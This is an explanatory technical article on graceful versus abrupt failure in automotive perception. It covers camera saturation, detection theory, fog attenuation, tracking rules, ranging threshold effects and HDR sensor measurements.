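# Graceful and Abrupt Failure of Driving Perception in Glare, Darkness and Bad Weather

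## What counts as graceful or abrupt failure in a driving perception system

Perception is the part of a driving system that uses sensor readings to work out which objects are near the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. Driverless cars depend on it, and so do driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Sun glare, darkness, fog, rain and snow all reduce the information that reaches the sensors. Engineers call a gradual decline in performance under these conditions graceful degradation, while a sudden collapse is an abrupt failure.

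Late on a winter afternoon, a car is following another on a motorway, 50 metres behind at 90 km/h, with its cruise control set to 110 km/h. The road bends west, and the low sun enters the forward camera's view just above the roof of the car ahead. Within about a second, the part of the image showing the back of that car turns white, and the software stops reporting a vehicle there. No component has broken, so an electrical test of the camera would find no fault. Whether the result is a flicker on the display or a collision depends on the components that come after the camera, and on whether the driver learns that the system has lost the car ahead.

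### From sunlight to the driver's alert

A camera measures the light that falls on each of its sensor elements, often several million of them, during a brief exposure. It records brightness and colour by direction but not distance, which software has to infer from the size, position and motion of things in the image. Each element has a maximum reading, which is 4,095 on a 12-bit sensor. An element at its maximum is saturated, and more light does not change its reading. The lens and a dirty windscreen scatter sunlight over the image, so the sky and the back of the car ahead may both read 4,095. The outline between them is then missing from that frame, and later processing of the frame cannot recover it. A shorter exposure would bring the sky back below the maximum, but it would also darken the car's shaded rear in the image.

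Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, groups the causes of perception failures into the perceiving car, its environment and the target. Glare involves all three because sunlight saturates the car's camera image and hides another vehicle. The grouping is useful because the same sunlight can be harmless if the windscreen is cleaner or the vehicle ahead has its lights on.

Fog and darkness usually weaken the image without erasing it. The standard measure of this is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the wanted signal divided by the size of the random variation around it. If the back of a car reads 100 units darker than the road behind it, and readings vary randomly by about 20 units, the SNR is 5 and the car stands out. If fog cuts the difference to 30 units, the SNR falls to 1.5 and the car's outline starts to be hard to tell apart from the noise.

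Some cars carry lidar or radar as well as cameras. Lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives a distance, and many thousands of pulses build up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog droplets and snowflakes weaken the pulses and send back echoes of their own. Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long to measure both an object's distance and, from the shift in frequency of the returning wave, how fast it is approaching or receding. Fog and sunlight hardly affect radar, but it locates objects coarsely in angle, so it may detect something 50 metres ahead without distinguishing a stopped car from a roadside sign. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description and is meant to use each sensor where it is strong.

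The sensor data then go to a model, usually a neural network, that gives each candidate object a score. The system reports an object only if its score exceeds a detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, the car ahead might score 0.90 in clear light, then 0.70, 0.52 and 0.48 as the glare grows. The last drop is the smallest, but it removes the car from the output. A lower threshold would keep the car in the output but also let in more false detections, and braking hard for a shadow is dangerous too. Williams gives two photographs, one in haze and one in snow, in which the widely used detector YOLOv8 missed vehicles. Two images are too few to show how often such errors happen, and Williams says only that the weather "potentially" caused them.

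An object tracker takes the model's detections and links them from one frame to the next. When detections of a vehicle stop, the tracker carries it forward for a short time on its last known course, so a gap of a few frames does little harm. After a longer gap, it deletes the vehicle. The planner, which chooses the car's speed and path, works from the tracker's list. In the motorway case, the list is now empty, so the cruise control accelerates towards 110 km/h, as it would on an empty road. Unless the list comes with some measure of uncertainty, the planner cannot distinguish a clear road from a white image.

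A degradation monitor judges whether perception is still good enough to rely on. It may measure the share of saturated pixels or compare the camera's output with the radar's. The driver's alert depends on this check. If there is no monitor, or it misses the problem, the result is a silent failure, a loss of performance that the system neither detects nor reports.

### The degradation curve

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of a condition. Degradation is graceful when performance falls roughly in proportion to the loss of input quality and leaves useful function and time to respond. Failure is abrupt when a small further loss of input quality removes most of the remaining performance. For example, a detector that drops from finding 72% of vehicles to 59% in one step of glare loses about a fifth of its remaining performance, while one that drops from 96% to 15% loses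 more than four fifths. There is no agreed threshold between graceful and abrupt failure, and one curve can contain both a long, gentle decline and a steep drop.

Studies of object detection often plot mean average precision (mAP) on the vertical axis. Suppose a set of images contains ten vehicles. With a strict threshold, the detector makes six detections, all correct, but finds only 60% of the vehicles. With a looser threshold, it makes twelve detections, nine of them correct, so it finds 90% of the vehicles but a quarter of its detections are false. Average precision combines the results over all thresholds into one number for one class of object. mAP is the mean of these numbers over classes such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection usually counts as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the object's true position well enough.

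mAP is convenient for comparing detectors but less so for judging a car, because a car runs at one chosen threshold and mAP combines results from all of them. mAP also averages across classes, so if a detector scores 60 on each of three classes, a fall in mAP from 60 to 40 can mean that every class became a third worse, or that the detector no longer finds any pedestrians.

Averaging over scenes can also make abrupt failure look graceful. Suppose a detector is tested on a hundred recordings, and in each one it detects the vehicle until glare reaches a certain level, then loses it completely. If that level differs from one recording to the next, average performance declines smoothly as glare increases. But a car on the road is in only one scene at a time, so its detector would still fail abruptly.

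How abrupt a failure looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Halving the visible distance in fog roughly doubles the light lost per metre, whether the change is from 800 to 400 metres or from 100 to 50. On an axis marked in metres of visibility, the second change takes up an eighth of the width of the first, so the same measurements look far steeper there than on a scale of doublings. A claim that a system fails gracefully is therefore incomplete without both the measure of performance and the measure of severity. Williams asks for something of this kind in safety arguments, and gives as an example of a plain statement that detection probability falls to 90% in heavy rain. That figure is only illustrative, and even a measured one would be a single point on the curve of performance against severity.

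A gradual decline in a sensor's performance can also lead to an abrupt change in the outcome for the car. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres every second. If the brakes take effect half a second after detection and then slow the car by 6 metres per second each second, it travels 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. If glare gradually shortens the distance at which the system detects a stationary vehicle from 150 metres to 90, the car still stops in time. If that distance falls to 80 metres, the car hits the vehicle at about 39 km/h, and at 60 metres the impact speed is about 68 km/h.

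### Three separate questions

People use "graceful" loosely to describe three different things: how fast performance falls as conditions worsen, whether the system detects the fall, and whether the vehicle changes its behaviour in time. To show how far these can diverge, the following table gives the percentage of vehicles that four imaginary systems detect as glare increases.

| Imaginary system | Clear | Glare 1 | Glare 2 | Glare 3 | Glare 4 | Monitor reports a problem | Car slows by itself |
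|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall, no monitor | 98 | 85 | 72 | 59 | 46 | never | never |
| Gradual fall, alert only | 98 | 85 | 72 | 59 | 46 | at glare 1 | never |
| Steep fall, early monitor | 98 | 97 | 96 | 15 | 3 | at glare 2 | at glare 2 |
| Steep fall, late monitor | 98 | 97 | 96 | 15 | 3 | at glare 3 | 4 seconds after glare 3 |

The system with a gradual fall and no monitor has a good curve, but it ends up missing more than half the vehicles while the car travels at full speed and the driver gets no warning. The steep system with an early monitor is probably safer despite its worse curve, because it slows the car before the drop. To do this, its monitor must measure the input, for instance the share of saturated pixels. A monitor that relied on missing detections would have had almost no evidence of a problem at glare 2, where the detector still finds 96% of vehicles.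 The late monitor's report is correct, but the car covers 120 metres at 30 metres per second before it begins to slow.

The alert-only system is harder to judge because it leaves the response to the driver. The third answer therefore depends on whether the driver is watching the road, understands the warning and has time to act. In a driverless car, nobody can receive the alert, so the vehicle has to bring itself to a stable stop, called its minimal risk condition.

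A system's response can be divided into intervals. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla about its driver-assistance system, asks for several of them separately. These include the time from when an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. The letter also asks what braking or steering the car does by the time the system disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Because the delays add up, a prompt alert helps little if the system was slow to recognise the condition.

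### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "graceful degradation" is older than driving automation. A briefing by Burroughs (1965), an American manufacturer, lists it among the advantages of a modular military computer, along with greater throughput from several processors. The idea was part of fault-tolerant computing, a term that Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, dates to the mid-1960s. If one of a computer's processors failed, the others could take over its work and the computer would keep running more slowly. *A measure of graceful degradation in parallel-computer systems* measures this with a score proportional to the number of data paths that still work after parts have failed, where each path consists of a processor, switches and a memory.

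Parhami places degradation near the end of a chain that runs from defect through fault, error and malfunction to degradation and failure, and illustrates it with a car's brakes. A weak joint in the fluid pipe is a defect. The joint breaks, fluid leaks, and the pedal produces too little pressure. The driver has to push harder, which is degraded performance, and the brakes have failed once they can no longer stop the car when needed. The driver learns of the trouble only at the degradation stage, unless the car has a working warning light for low fluid, so the example already separates how bad a loss is from whether anyone knows about it.

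The computing sense of graceful failure only partly fits glare. In computing, the system loses parts, and testing each part can identify the broken one. A camera facing the sun has no broken parts, so a hardware self-test would find no fault.

The vision scientist David Marr used "graceful degradation" in a sense closer to the one that driving needs. His 1976 principle was that poorer input data should still, wherever possible, yield at least part of the answer. He described this as a condition of continuity between stages of processing. For example, a rough two-dimensional description of a drawing should still allow a rough three-dimensional description of the thing drawn. Marr meant the principle as a guide to designing algorithms that might explain human vision, so it doesn't show that any detector degrades this way. A fixed detection threshold goes against the principle, because an object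 whose score falls slightly below the threshold is not reported at all.

Resilience engineering, which examines how organisations and technical systems cope with surprises, has its own account of abrupt failure. David Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods writes that he has pointed to this problem in autonomous systems since 1987, and that others have played it down in the belief that the next advance in algorithms would remove it. Graceful extensibility, his opposite of brittleness, requires more than a gradual decline in performance. The system must be able to draw on new resources at its boundary, as an emergency department does when it reorganises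 for a mass-casualty event.

In an assisted car, the obvious extra resource is the driver. This fits Woods's general observation that deployed systems fail less often than their design would suggest because people compensate for gaps in the design. His cases come from hospitals, the Columbia space shuttle accident, and power and computing infrastructure, so for cameras and lidar his account is a hypothesis to test. He uses "saturation" to mean that a system has used up its capacity to respond, which is unrelated to saturated pixels.

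### Operating envelope and operational design domain

Woods holds that every system has an envelope of performance, whose edge may be sharp or blurred, fixed or moving, well understood or misunderstood. For a driving system, the envelope is the range of conditions in which it actually performs acceptably. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions for which the maker says it designed the system. Testing can bring the two closer together, but nothing guarantees that they match.

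A maker might state that its system is for motorways in daylight, without heavy rain or fog. The winter afternoon of the opening case meets all these conditions. But the system's envelope may end at a certain sun angle, which may shift with the dirt on the windscreen and the colour of the vehicle ahead. Past that angle, the car is inside its ODD but outside its envelope, and checking the clock, the map and the weather report would not reveal the problem. Conversely, a system may cope with light fog although its maker excludes fog. This causes no immediate harm, but it could teach drivers to trust the car in thicker fog. Woods found that, in general, people's estimates of where a boundary lies easily become misplaced and overconfident, which is a reason to measure the envelope instead of inferring it from the ODD.

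In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility partly in terms of the system's envelope, as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them, and the letter notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. Whether a sunset counts as reduced visibility therefore depends on the car as well as the light. To establish the envelope, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the corresponding visibility range or fog density, because a detection distance in fog cannot be placed on a degradation curve without it.

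## What signal and detection theory predict

Detection theory is the statistics of deciding whether noisy data contain a signal. Its simplest case gives an exact degradation curve, with a steep drop even when the signal fades smoothly. The calculation includes no neural network or real camera, so the drop comes from the noise and the threshold alone.

### The detection curve

Suppose a detector must decide whether an image patch contains the dark rear of a car. The car's exact appearance in the patch is known, and the only disturbance is normally distributed (Gaussian) noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. For this case, Iowa State University's lecture notes *Coherent Detection* derive the detector that finds the most cars for a given false-alarm rate. It multiplies each pixel by the value the car would produce there, adds up the products and reports a car if the sum exceeds a threshold.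 The car's contributions to the sum all have the same sign, while those of the noise partly cancel.

The sum varies randomly around zero when there is no car in the patch, and by the same amount around a higher average when there is one. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations of the sum, is called d′ ("d-prime"). For a patch of uniform darkness, d′ is the SNR of one pixel multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels. A car that covers 16 pixels and whose per-pixel SNR has fallen to 1.5 in fog therefore has a d′ of 6.

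Let Q(z) be the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its average. If the threshold is t standard deviations above zero, noise alone exceeds it with probability Q(t). This is the false-alarm probability, P_FA, so choosing P_FA fixes the threshold at t = Q⁻¹(P_FA). A car moves the average up by d′, and the sum then has to exceed its own average by only t − d′. The detection probability is therefore

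P_D = Q(Q⁻¹(P_FA) − d′).

At a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above the noise average. A signal with a d′ of 6 averages 2.28 standard deviations above the threshold, so the detector finds it about 99% of the time. Detection falls to 90% at a d′ of 5, 61% at 4, 24% at 3 and 4% at 2. A fall in d′ from 20 to 6 removes 70% of the signal but only about 1% of the detections. A fall from 4 to 3 removes a quarter of the signal and three fifths of the detections, which comes close to the definition of abrupt failure.

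A lower threshold moves the drop in detection to weaker signals without changing its shape. At a d′ of 3, raising the false-alarm probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 raises detection from 24% to 75%. But a detector makes this decision at many places in every image. With 1,000 places and 20 images a second, the same change raises the number of false alarms from two a second to 200.

### How fog moves a car down the curve

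Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own, which the droplets scatter towards the camera. The meteorologist Koschmieder described the effect in 1924, in what Middleton (1950), in *The Attenuation of Contrast by the Atmosphere*, considered the first reasonably satisfactory theory of how far one can see through air. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses the same model to add fog to camera images. If an object has brightness J up close and the fog itself has brightness A, then at distance x the camera receives

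I(x) = J·e^(−βx) + A·(1 − e^(−βx)),

where β, the extinction coefficient, is larger in denser fog. Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. If the background is the horizon sky, its brightness is A at every distance. Subtracting A from I(x) leaves (J − A)·e^(−βx), and dividing by A gives Koschmieder's law, C(x) = C(0)·e^(−βx).

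Visibility figures combine this law with a conventional limit for the weakest contrast a person can see. With a limit of 5%, visibility is about 3/β. Fog officially means a visibility below 1 km, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) converts to a β of at least 0.003 per metre. The moderate fog in *FogDrive* has a β of 0.03, ten times that minimum, and a visibility of about 100 metres. The Ocean Optics Web Book uses a limit of 2%, which would put the visibility in the same fog at 130 metres.

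To combine the law with the detection curve, suppose a car has a d′ of 20 without fog and the noise stays constant. In fog with a β of 0.03, its d′ at distance x is then 20e^(−0.03x). The last column of the table is the chance of three detections in a row.

| Distance | Contrast left | d′ | Detected in one frame | Detected in three frames running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 55% | 11.0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
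| 40 m | 30% | 6.0 | 99% | 97% |
| 50 m | 22% | 4.5 | 77% | 46% |
| 63 m | 15% | 3.0 | 24% | 1% |
| 80 m | 9% | 1.8 | 3% | below 0.1% |

Contrast halves every 23 metres. The first halving has no measurable effect on detection, but the one between 40 and 63 metres eliminates three quarters of detections. Detection depends only on the product of β and x, so the same drop occurs at a fixed distance when the fog thickens. For a car 50 metres ahead, detection falls from 99% to 24% as visibility declines from about 125 metres to 79. Doubling the signal strength, for example with a better lens, moves the drop 23 metres farther away, however good the camera was to begin with. In fog twice as dense, the same improvement moves it less than 12 metres.

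The distance at which detection drops off matters for braking. With the same brakes as in the earlier stopping example, a car at 90 km/h needs about 65 metres to stop, and at that distance the system detects a stationary car in a single frame only 19% of the time. At 72 km/h the car needs 43 metres, and the detection rate at that distance is 96%. Slowing down by a fifth therefore brings the stopping distance to the near side of the drop, but to set its speed this way the system needs an estimate of where the drop occurs.

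The example leaves out the shrinking of the car's image with distance. The number of pixels the car covers is inversely proportional to the square of its distance, so d′ is inversely proportional to distance even in clear air. If d′ is again 6 at 40 metres, this extra loss lowers it to 1.9 at 63 metres, and detection falls to about 4% instead of 24%.

An abstract collected in *Best Practices for Road Weather Management Version 2.0* limits Koschmieder's law to daytime views of objects that give off no light. That excludes headlights, tail lights and any night scene in which the car's own beams light up the fog. In experiments with artificial lighting, Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati found that the angle of the light can substantially change what drivers and driver-assistance cameras see (*On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*). Two fogs with the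 same official visibility can therefore affect a camera quite differently.

The model is also disputed at short distances. *Visibility*, a paper in a meteorological journal, holds that it works for ordinary objects tens of kilometres away but not at hundreds of metres, where an object looks much larger than the finest detail the eye can resolve. The objection is more to the fixed contrast limit than to the exponential loss of contrast. Detection theory supports this objection, because a signal spread over many pixels can have a high d′ at a contrast well below 5%. A roadside instrument's visibility reading therefore doesn't by itself give the distance at which a particular camera can no longer detect a particular car.

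### What tracking rules and averaging do to the slope

A tracker's rule for adding objects to its list also changes the curve. Suppose it accepts a new object only after three detections in a row. If the frames are independent, a detection probability of 61% becomes 0.61 cubed, or about 23%, while a probability of 99% falls only to about 97%. As the table shows, the drop becomes steeper and starts closer to the car.

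The rule also allows a lower single-frame threshold, which partly offsets this. At the original threshold, the probability of three false alarms in a row at the same place is one in a trillion, far lower than necessary. An engineer could lower the threshold until noise exceeds it 4.6% of the time, and three false alarms in a row would still occur only about once in 10,000 attempts. The probability of three detections in a row is then 97% at a d′ of 4, 74% at 3 and 24% at 2. In the fog example, it falls from 97% to 24% between 54 and 77 metres, a drop about as steep as the original single-frame one but 14 metres farther away. Requiring three detections therefore steepens the curve in metres only if the threshold is left unchanged.

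This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but successive frames from a car are often far from independent. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, while the fog, the background and the angle of view stay nearly the same. If the detector misses a grey van because it blends into a grey wall, it will probably miss the van in the next frame too. If all three frames always agreed, the 61% would not change. Real figures should lie between 61% and the result for independent frames, but the calculation can't be used to work out where.

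Under the same rule, with independent frames at 20 a second, the average time until the first three detections in a row is 0.15 seconds at a d′ of 6, 0.44 seconds at 4 and 4.9 seconds at 3. The tracker may therefore still pick up the object eventually, but the delay rises as abruptly as detection falls.

A tracker usually takes longer to drop an object than to add one. If it drops a vehicle after five consecutive misses, the chance of dropping it in any particular five frames is about 1% at a d′ of 4 and 26% at a d′ of 3. A car that was already following another vehicle before the fog thickened would keep tracking it in conditions where it would take a long time to start tracking a new one.

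Averaging over different vehicles, by contrast, makes the decline more gradual. Three vehicles might have a d′ of 10, 20 and 40 without fog, perhaps because their colours stand out to different degrees. Detection of the faintest falls from 99% to 24% between 17 and 40 metres. The same fall happens between 40 and 63 metres for the next vehicle, and between 63 and 86 metres for the most conspicuous. The average detection rate falls almost linearly, from 99.6% at 17 metres to 74% at 40, 42% at 63 and 9% at 86.

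This may be one reason why performance seems to decline gradually in some tests. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) added artificial fog to 7,480 street images, at visibilities from 750 metres down to 30, and ran six object detectors on them. Fog had a linear effect on the average scores. The images contain vehicles of many colours at many distances, so the linear average could come from steep drops for individual vehicles at different fog densities, or from a gradual decline for each vehicle.

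The strength of a single object's signal can also vary. Brown (2008), in *Statistical Detection Theory*, lists turbulence in the air and speckle, an irregular pattern in reflected waves, among the causes. Suppose that d′ is half its average value in half of the frames and one and a half times the average in the rest. Detection is then 62% at an average d′ of 6, 52% at 4 and 40% at 3, compared with 99%, 61% and 24% for a steady signal. Detection falls more gradually because weak frames cause some misses in good conditions and strong frames allow some detections in bad ones. Unlike the flattening that comes from averaging over different vehicles, this would occur within an individual car, as detections that come and go.

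### When the estimate locks on to the wrong peak

A driving system also has to locate objects, and position errors can jump even when detection is still good. A radar or lidar can time an echo by sliding a copy of the transmitted pulse along the received signal and measuring how well the two match at each delay. The delay with the best match gives the time of arrival. For some pulses, a plot of match against delay has smaller peaks beside the main one. Weak noise only shifts the top of the main peak slightly, but stronger noise sometimes lifts a smaller peak above it, and the estimate then jumps there. Engineers call this sudden growth in error below a critical SNR the threshold effect.

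Mallat, Gezici and colleagues simulated 1,000 echoes at each of three noise levels, for three radio pulses of the same width (*Statistics of the MLE and Approximate Upper and Lower Bounds*, 2014). One was a plain pulse, whose match has a single peak. The other two oscillated rapidly, at 4 and 8 billion cycles per second (GHz), which makes the main peak sharper but adds others beside it. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) timing error in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second, with the Cramér–Rao bound in brackets. This bound is the smallest error that theory allows if one considers only the area around the main peak. SNR is a power ratio, given in decibels, and the square root of that ratio is d′.

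| Pulse | 20 dB (d′ = 10) | 15 dB (d′ = 5.6) | 10 dB (d′ = 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24 (24) | 46 (43) | 123 (76) |
| 4 GHz | 4 (4) | 31 (7) | 196 (12) |
| 8 GHz | 14 (2) | 50 (3.5) | 198 (6.3) |

The plain pulse is the least accurate in good conditions and the most accurate in the worst. From 20 to 10 dB, its error grows about fivefold, while the 4 GHz pulse's error grows nearly fiftyfold. At 15 dB, 15 of the 1,000 estimates for the 4 GHz pulse had left the main peak. Because the next peak is 250 picoseconds away, those 15 estimates account for almost all of the 31-picosecond error. At the same d′ of 5.6, the detection curve gives a probability of 97%, so a system could detect nearly every object and still put a few in the wrong place.

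The errors in the table correspond to only about a millimetre to 6 centimetres of light travel, because the simulation searched a window of just 1.8 billionths of a second. A driving sensor searches a much longer window, so a wrong peak could put a car many metres from its true position. The estimator returns a single number, which does not show whether the estimate has jumped to a wrong peak. To detect a jump, a monitor would have to check the whole plot, for example by measuring how far the highest peak stands above the second highest.

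The Cramér–Rao bound does not show the threshold because it depends only on the shape of the main peak. The Barankin and Ziv–Zakai bounds also take distant peaks into account. The Barankin bound does this by comparing the true value with test values elsewhere in the range. Mallat and colleagues found that a simplified form of the Barankin bound puts the start of the accurate region at far too low an SNR, which makes a sensor look more tolerant of noise than it is. They found the Ziv–Zakai bound accurate on this point.

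The Ziv–Zakai bound treats position estimation as a detection problem. An estimator accurate to within a distance h must be able to distinguish signals from two positions h apart. For a row of K antennas, Decarli and Dardari (2026), in *Ziv-Zakai Bound for Near-Field Localization and Sensing*, give the lowest possible probability of confusing the two as Q(√(K·SNR·(1 − ρ))), where ρ is the similarity of the two signals, from 0 to 1. Neighbouring positions have similar signals, but confusing them causes only a small error. A secondary peak corresponds to a distant position whose signal is also fairly similar, so confusion is likely and causes a large error. The bound adds up these probabilities over all separations, giving more weight to larger separations.

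For an object up to 5 metres from a row of antennas 1 metre wide, Decarli and Dardari found that the bound agrees with Cramér–Rao at high SNR. At low SNR it levels off at an error of about 1.4 metres, the same as guessing from the 5-metre range alone. Between the two, the error rises steeply above the Cramér–Rao bound as SNR falls. With fewer antennas across the same width, the secondary peaks are higher and the rise begins at a higher SNR. *One ISAC Array, Two Worst Cases* (2026), which analyses antennas used for both communication and sensing, finds that hardware faults have a similar effect. They lower the main peak and raise its neighbours, so a faulty array needs a higher SNR to avoid gross errors.

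The abruptness of the jump depends on how many wrong positions are available. Merhav (2010), in *Threshold Effects in Parameter Estimation as Phase Transitions in Statistical Mechanics*, writes the average squared error as roughly the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary small error around the main peak, which is inversely proportional to the square of d′. The second comes from gross errors and is proportional to K·e^(−d′²/4), where K now stands for the number of clearly different positions. With 1,000 positions, the probability of a gross error rises from about 0.01% to 12% as d′ falls from 8 to 6, while the first term less than doubles.

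Even so, Merhav calls the decline in accuracy graceful when the signal's bandwidth, which determines how finely it can separate positions, is fixed. The jump in error becomes sharp only in a mathematical limit where the bandwidth grows exponentially with the signal's duration. A real sensor has a fixed bandwidth, so its error curve is smooth, though it can still be steep enough to matter on the road. Merhav also notes that estimating only a signal's strength has no threshold, because there is no second peak that the estimate could jump to. A sensor can therefore lose accuracy gradually when measuring an echo's brightness but abruptly when measuring distance from the same echo.

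Many lidars choose a peak by counting returning photons over thousands of laser pulses, sorting them by arrival time into bins, and taking the fullest bin as the distance. In *An on-chip Pixel Processing Approach with 2.4µs latency for Asynchronous Read-out*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated that the fullest bin has a 99% chance of being the correct one at an SNR of about 18. This SNR isn't directly comparable to the d′ of 6 in the camera example, because it counts all returning photons and the correct bin in their set-up receives only about a quarter of them. The excess in that bin is therefore about 4.5 times the random variation of the background. The calculation also includes only seven background bins, and each additional bin would make it more likely that noise produces the fullest one.

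Liu and colleagues assume a single reflecting object and independent photon counts, though they note that neither assumption is strictly true. Echoes from fog violate the first. If the echo from droplets near the sensor is stronger than the echo from the car, the lidar selects the wrong peak in frame after frame, and counting more photons or requiring three hits in a row does not help.

### Known signals, Gaussian noise and trained networks

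The assumption that noise is normal matters most in the tail of the distribution, where detectors set their thresholds. Laplacian noise with the same standard deviation produces large values more often. For a detector that compares one reading with the old threshold of 3.72, it raises the false-alarm probability from 1 in 10,000 to 26 in 10,000. Restoring the original rate requires a threshold of 6.02, which lowers detection at a d′ of 6 from 99% to 48%. Summing many independent pixels makes the noise more nearly normal, but falling snow or reflections on a wet road can affect whole groups of pixels at once. The Iowa State notes derive a different detector for Laplacian noise, which limits the influence of any single large reading. Saturation doesn't fit either model, because it removes the signal instead of adding noise to it.

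The assumption that the signal is known is less realistic. A detector on the road has to find cars of any colour, at any angle and anywhere in the image, even when they are partly hidden. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, measured how much uncertainty about position alone reduces sensitivity. When a simple striped patch could appear in any of 16 places instead of one, both a trained network and the mathematically best detector became about half as sensitive. They therefore needed about twice the contrast, which in the fog example would mean getting 23 metres closer.

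The same experiments compared networks directly with the theoretical optimum. Reith and Wandell simulated a camera whose only noise was the random arrival of photons, and trained the network ResNet-18 on up to 300,000 images to tell a given pattern from a blank field. Its sensitivity was within 3% of the optimum on average for stripes and within 6% for faces, but only about a third of the optimum for irregular textures. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of a striped image, the network lost 70% of its sensitivity relative to the optimum, although the theory predicts no loss because the total signal is unchanged.

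Two older networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, also performed at chance for faint stripes that the best detector could still pick up to some extent. A network can therefore fail at contrasts where noise still allows some detection. ResNet-18's good results may not fully carry over to a car, because the researchers trained it separately for each pattern and contrast level and then tested it under the same conditions. When a network trained mostly on clear days encounters fog, both the signal and the background change, and no formula based on d′ predicts its scores.

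The detection curve is an upper limit on how well any network can detect a car using only the pixels of one patch in one frame, with the stated signal and noise. A driving system may have other evidence, such as the car's shadow, its motion over many frames or a radar echo, and could find the car at a contrast where the patch alone would be useless.

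## Laboratory measurements of cameras, lidar and radar in glare, darkness and fog

Signal and noise are inputs to the detection curve. In a real sensor, they depend on how it collects light and reads out the result, and on what other light or echoes reach it. Bench and fog-chamber measurements can separate these causes.

### Noise and saturation in a camera pixel

During an exposure, each pixel turns incoming photons into electrons. Suppose a car's pale bumper adds S electrons to every pixel it covers, and light scattered in the lens and windscreen adds B electrons to the whole area. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The readout circuit adds r electrons of noise of its own, which gives

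SNR = S/√(S + B + r²).

For a signal of S = 100 electrons and read noise of r = 2 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 9.8 without stray light, 7.0 with B = 100 electrons of stray light, 3.0 at B = 1,000 and 1.05 at B = 9,000. Software can subtract the average stray light but not its random variation, which is about 95 electrons at B = 9,000, nearly as large as the signal.

This decline is gradual, and a large object's many pixels can compensate for it. If the bumper covers 1,600 pixels, its d′ is 40 times the SNR of one pixel, or 42 at B = 9,000, and the ideal detector would almost never miss it. But suppose that a pixel can hold only 10,000 electrons. At B = 9,000, the bumper reads 9,100 and its surroundings 9,000. If the stray light rises by 11%, to 10,000, both read 10,000 and d′ drops to zero, however many pixels the bumper covers.

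Darkness lowers S and reduces the SNR continuously, with no such abrupt drop, but the loss steepens in very dim light. If S falls from 100 to 25, the SNR roughly halves, from 9.8 to 4.6. The same fourfold reduction from 4 to 1 cuts the SNR by more than two thirds, from 1.4 to 0.45, because read noise, which does not shrink with the signal, now dominates.

### Dynamic range and the dips between exposures

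A sensor's dynamic range is the largest signal it can record without saturating, divided by the smallest it can distinguish from noise. In decibels, it is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. The pixel above has a ratio of 10,000 to 2, or 74 dB, which is too little for a scene with both the sun and a shaded car.

In *Automotive CMOS Image Sensor Family with 2.1µm LFM Pixel*, Innocent, Velichko and colleagues describe a sensor from the chip maker onsemi that extends dynamic range in two ways. When a pixel's photodiode is full, surplus electrons flow into a capacitor, so the pixel can hold 600,000 electrons and the sensor reaches 110 dB in one exposure. A second, much shorter exposure records the brightest parts of the scene and raises the total to as much as 150 dB, or about 32 million to 1.

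The extra capacity makes the loss gradual instead of sudden. At B = 100,000, a 10,000-electron pixel is far into saturation. A 600,000-electron pixel would still record the bumper at an SNR of about 0.3, ignoring read noise. Together, 1,600 such pixels would give a d′ of about 13.

When a sensor merges a long and a short exposure, its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) drops at the brightness where it switches from one to the other. Just before the long exposure saturates, the SNR is over 40 dB, so the noise is less than 1% of the reading. If the short exposure is one seventieth as long, a slightly brighter part of the scene yields only about 8,600 electrons, and the SNR drops to just under 30 dB, or noise of about 3%. The SNR rises again as the scene gets brighter. The ratio of the two exposures determines how far the SNR drops, and Innocent and colleagues give three examples.

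| Long exposure ÷ short exposure | SNR at the switch | Total dynamic range |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 32 dB | 143 dB |
| 70 | just under 30 dB | 146 dB |
| 100 | 26 dB | 150 dB |

The sensor's SNR also dips where it switches between readings of the photodiode and the capacitor. At one of these switches the SNR is about 30 dB up to 100 °C and 25 dB at 125 °C. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) reported that a larger pixel already fell from 32 dB at 25 °C to 25 dB at 100 °C. onsemi claims that rival designs, which split each pixel into a large and a small part, can drop well below 25 dB when hot, but this is a manufacturer describing its competitors. onsemi's 150 dB figure for its own sensor also rests partly on extrapolation, because the test lamp was too weak to reach the top of the range.

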